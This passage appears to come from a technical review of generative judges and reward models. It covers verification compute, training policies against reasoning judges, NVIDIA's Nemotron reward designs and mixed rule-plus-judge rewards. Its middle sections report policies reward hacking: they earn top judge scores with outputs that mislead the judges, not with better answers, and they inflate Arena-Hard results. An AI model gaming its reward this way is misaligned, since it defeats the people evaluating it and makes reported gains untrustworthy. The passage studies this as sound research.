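Scoring the 32 solutions with the scalar model took 2% as much computation as generating them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative judge with 32 billion parameters, took over 50% more computation than generating them. Heimdall used nearly 76 times as much computation as the scalar model, though its size alone accounts for a factor of about 20. Even so, checking each solution twice with Heimdall became the better choice once the total compute budget exceeded the amount needed to generate about 35 solutions. A strong judge can therefore become worth using at a much smaller compute budget than the judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters needed in Singhi and colleagues' tests.

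Whether extra checks help depends on which mistakes the judges share. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a builder who draws many solutions and submits a random one from those the judge accepts. If a share $p$ of the solutions is right, and the judge accepts right ones with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$, the success rate can't rise above

$$\frac{p\tau}{p\tau + (1-p)f}.$$

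On MATH-500, a judge chosen at random from a pool of eight accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If half the solutions are right, this limits success to 64.7%. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 95.5% of right answers but 53.4% of wrong ones, which lowers the limit to 64.1%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and asking again only confirmed these mistakes. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote accepted fewer wrong answers than a single call and raised success by 4.8 points when there were 64 solutions to choose from.

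Iyengar concludes that no fixed division of the budget works everywhere. A rule based on Singhi and colleagues' exponents came within 0.05 points of the best division on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA. Choosing the division after measuring the judge's errors on a small set of labeled problems came within 0.1 points on both.

Recent results on mathematics still suggest caution about using compute to check answers. The verifier in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (November 2026), which either certifies an answer or declines to, used as many tokens per problem as 8.5 new solutions would take. Of the answers it certified, 87.6% were right, compared with 82.9% of those accepted by a vote among eight solutions. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that a longer first attempt used compute more efficiently than checking afterwards. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026)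 reports that models of up to 7 billion parameters did better by sampling repeatedly than by revising their own answers with the same number of tokens.

### Training policies with reasoning judges

A judge's mistakes can do more harm when training a model than when picking answers, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. Liu and colleagues tested whether a judge that reasons prevents this.

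OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the reference judge. It scored answers to general user requests from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples for smaller judges built on Qwen3. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. The main reasoning judges, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning, a step called distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning, with a reward that fell as the squared error of their scores grew. This stage mainly taught them to finish in the right format.

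Each judge's expected score then served as the reward for training three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used about 117,000 new requests and ran for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies on 1,000 other requests. Hosting a reasoning judge took as many GPUs as training the policy.

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum of 9 from their own judge, while their grades from gpt-oss-120b rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

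With the distilled reasoning judges, the grades from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. A smaller distilled judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reduced the hacking but did not eliminate it.

#### Which part of the reasoning judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why. The table shows each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

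| Judge | Agreement | Policies' grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell (reward hacking) |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell (reward hacking) |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Fell (reward hacking) |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Fell (reward hacking) |
| 4B, distilled | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, distilled, about 982 tokens | 89.3 | High |
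| 8B, distilled, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better than with 43 tokens, but not as high as with 982 |
| 8B, distilled, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with 200 tokens |

Training policies with judges that had learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing the reference judge's reasoning, led to the same hacking as training with non-reasoning judges. At 4 billion parameters, these reasoning judges and those that had seen the reference judge's reasoning differed by less than one point in agreement, yet the grades of the policies trained with them moved in opposite directions.

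Rubrics didn't stop policies from hacking the 14B non-reasoning judge either, even though its agreement rose to 89.72, slightly above the best reasoning judge's 89.34. gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each request, and the judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when scoring the policies during theirs.

Longer reasoning helped. The researchers set gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort and trained an 8B judge on each kind of rationale. Only the judge trained on high-effort rationales led to consistently high grades. Distillation also mattered, since Qwen3-4B used as a reasoning judge without further training gave the policies only a limited improvement.

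#### What the high grades meant

Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found that the high grades came from outputs that misled the judges, not from better answers. Rewriting the instructions to gpt-oss-120b several times did not correct its grades.

The same error occurred with a different grader, GPT-4.1, which compares two answers in Arena-Hard v2. This Llama policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, more than Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). Another Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 86.2% on hard prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3 (86.8%). Neither policy had been trained with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The Qwen policies didn't score this high, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

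Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the reference judge's reasoning to be effective. "Effective" is misleading, because it refers to grades that the policies didn't deserve. A judge that learns to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably also learns its weaknesses, so an output that misleads one will mislead the other. Judges trained without that reasoning have different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b could detect when a policy exploited them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation directly.

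So neither agreement with a reference judge nor a high score from it shows that a policy has improved. With the non-reasoning judges, the reference judge's grades at least fell visibly, and a developer could have stopped training at the peak, but with the distilled judges every automatic measure looked good. The study also didn't measure fidelity, which is whether the judges' rationales named the right reasons. Fidelity predicted policy quality in Lai and colleagues' tests, but this study can't show whether it would have given a warning here.

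Because the experiment used small policies and a single reference model, and ran for longer than some developers would train, it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. Still, it weakens any claim of improvement that rests only on Arena-Hard or a similar benchmark, including the Qwen team's claim of gains for policies trained with a judge that was rewarded for its reasons.

### How NVIDIA trains its models with judges

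NVIDIA's technical reports show how one large developer uses generative reward models. The judge for Nemotron 3 Nano started from Qwen3-235B, a model much larger than the one it helped to train. It reads two answers, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and then ranks the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). Its own training combined people's preferences with synthetic safety data and used the reward

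$$R = -10\, I_{\text{format}} - |\Delta h_1| - |\Delta h_2| - |\Delta r|,$$

where $I_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for a badly formatted output and 0 otherwise, and the other terms are the errors in the two scores and the ranking. A judge that misses one score and the ranking by one point each gets −2. Like the graded reward for the Indian-language judge, this still separates rationales that all pick the right answer.

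When NVIDIA trained the policy with this judge, the policy began to write much longer reasoning before its answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* distinguishes this from reward hacking, because the judge saw only the final answers. NVIDIA added a bonus for reasoning and answers that were shorter than others in the same group, and another for the shortest response if its quality score was in the top fifth. It reports that verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy.

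By October 2026, NVIDIA was using different kinds of rewards for different tasks. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, it trained several specialist models and then taught one model to imitate them all. The chat specialist learned from a generative reward model that scores answers on several rubrics and averages the scores. For mathematics and science, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked whether the final answer was right. For coding, programs ran the code and tested it.

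NVIDIA also trained the new chat judge with a penalty for long reasoning, so that it takes less compute to run. In the Meta and Yale study, judges with shorter reasoning were easier to exploit, so the penalty could make this judge easier to exploit too. NVIDIA says it evaluated the resulting policies on an internal chat benchmark but doesn't report how the penalty affected them. The reports also don't separate the effect of training with the judge from the effects of the other training stages.

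### Combining the judge with checkable rewards

A builder can limit the damage from a misled judge by giving its score less weight than a correct answer. Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents*, did this for agents that search the web and run code. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rule}} + 0.3\, R_{\text{judge}},$$

where the first term depends on whether the final answer is right, and the judge scores the agent's work from 0 to 1. If a right answer earns 1 from the rule, a wrong one can earn at most 0.3, however much the judge likes it.

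On GAIA, a test of research tasks, the agent scored 34.0% without the judge and 36.9% when its reward included the judge's score. It reached 43.7% when it also revised its attempts during training in response to the judge's critiques. The test has 103 questions, so using the score added three correct answers and using the critiques added another seven. Critiques can apparently be more useful for training than they were for revising answers in JETTS, although the judge and tasks also differed.

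Two other projects use rubric-based judges in similar ways. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) checks whether a software agent's code works and also uses a judge to choose which of the agent's runs to imitate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) first trains the judge to apply rubrics. It uses the median score from several frontier models as the label so that the judge doesn't learn a single model's errors.

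Adding a rule protects the policy only when some of its answers are right. If every answer in a group is wrong, the rule gives them all the same reward, so the judge's score alone determines which answers the policy learns to repeat.
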